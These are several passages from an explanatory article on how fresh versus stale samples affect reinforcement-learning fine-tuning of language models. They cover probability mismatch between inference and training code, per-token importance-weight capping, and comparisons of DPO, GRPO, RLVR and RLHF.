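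Training may not be exactly on-policy even if it refreshes its weights at every update. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the programs for generating text and for training on it often compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, due to rounding or because a mixture-of-experts model sends a token to different components. These differences add to the effect of delay. They also vary greatly between tokens, so one fixed clipping range can be too tight for most tokens and too loose for a few.

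### Which intuition misled researchers

Researchers erred more by believing that language models could do without sampling than by believing that they needed fresh samples. Training on the model's own responses worked better than training on fixed datasets in experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the model's own responses became less useful when they were not replaced with new ones. These studies used different losses, models and kinds of reward, so their agreement is more convincing than the performance gap in any one of them.

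RLHF does not require strictly on-policy sampling, and RL theory never did either. RL researchers use importance weights and replay buffers so that they can reuse old data. They warned that old data become less useful as the policy moves away from the one that generated them, and the same is true of language models. Language models can still be trained on older samples than the calculation for a 1,000-token response suggests, partly because developers compute and cap an importance weight for each token separately, which adds some bias but greatly reduces noise.

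DPO performed about as well as GRPO when its responses were regularly refreshed, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice between a classification loss and a policy gradient. A fixed dataset can still be sensible when generating new responses takes too much compute, when the existing responses came from the starting model, or when the task is as simple as writing two words.

In RLVR, checking each fresh response gives a reliable new result. In RLHF with a frozen reward model, fresh responses instead help the policy make better use of preferences that people have already given. Only new human comparisons can correct the reward model's errors.
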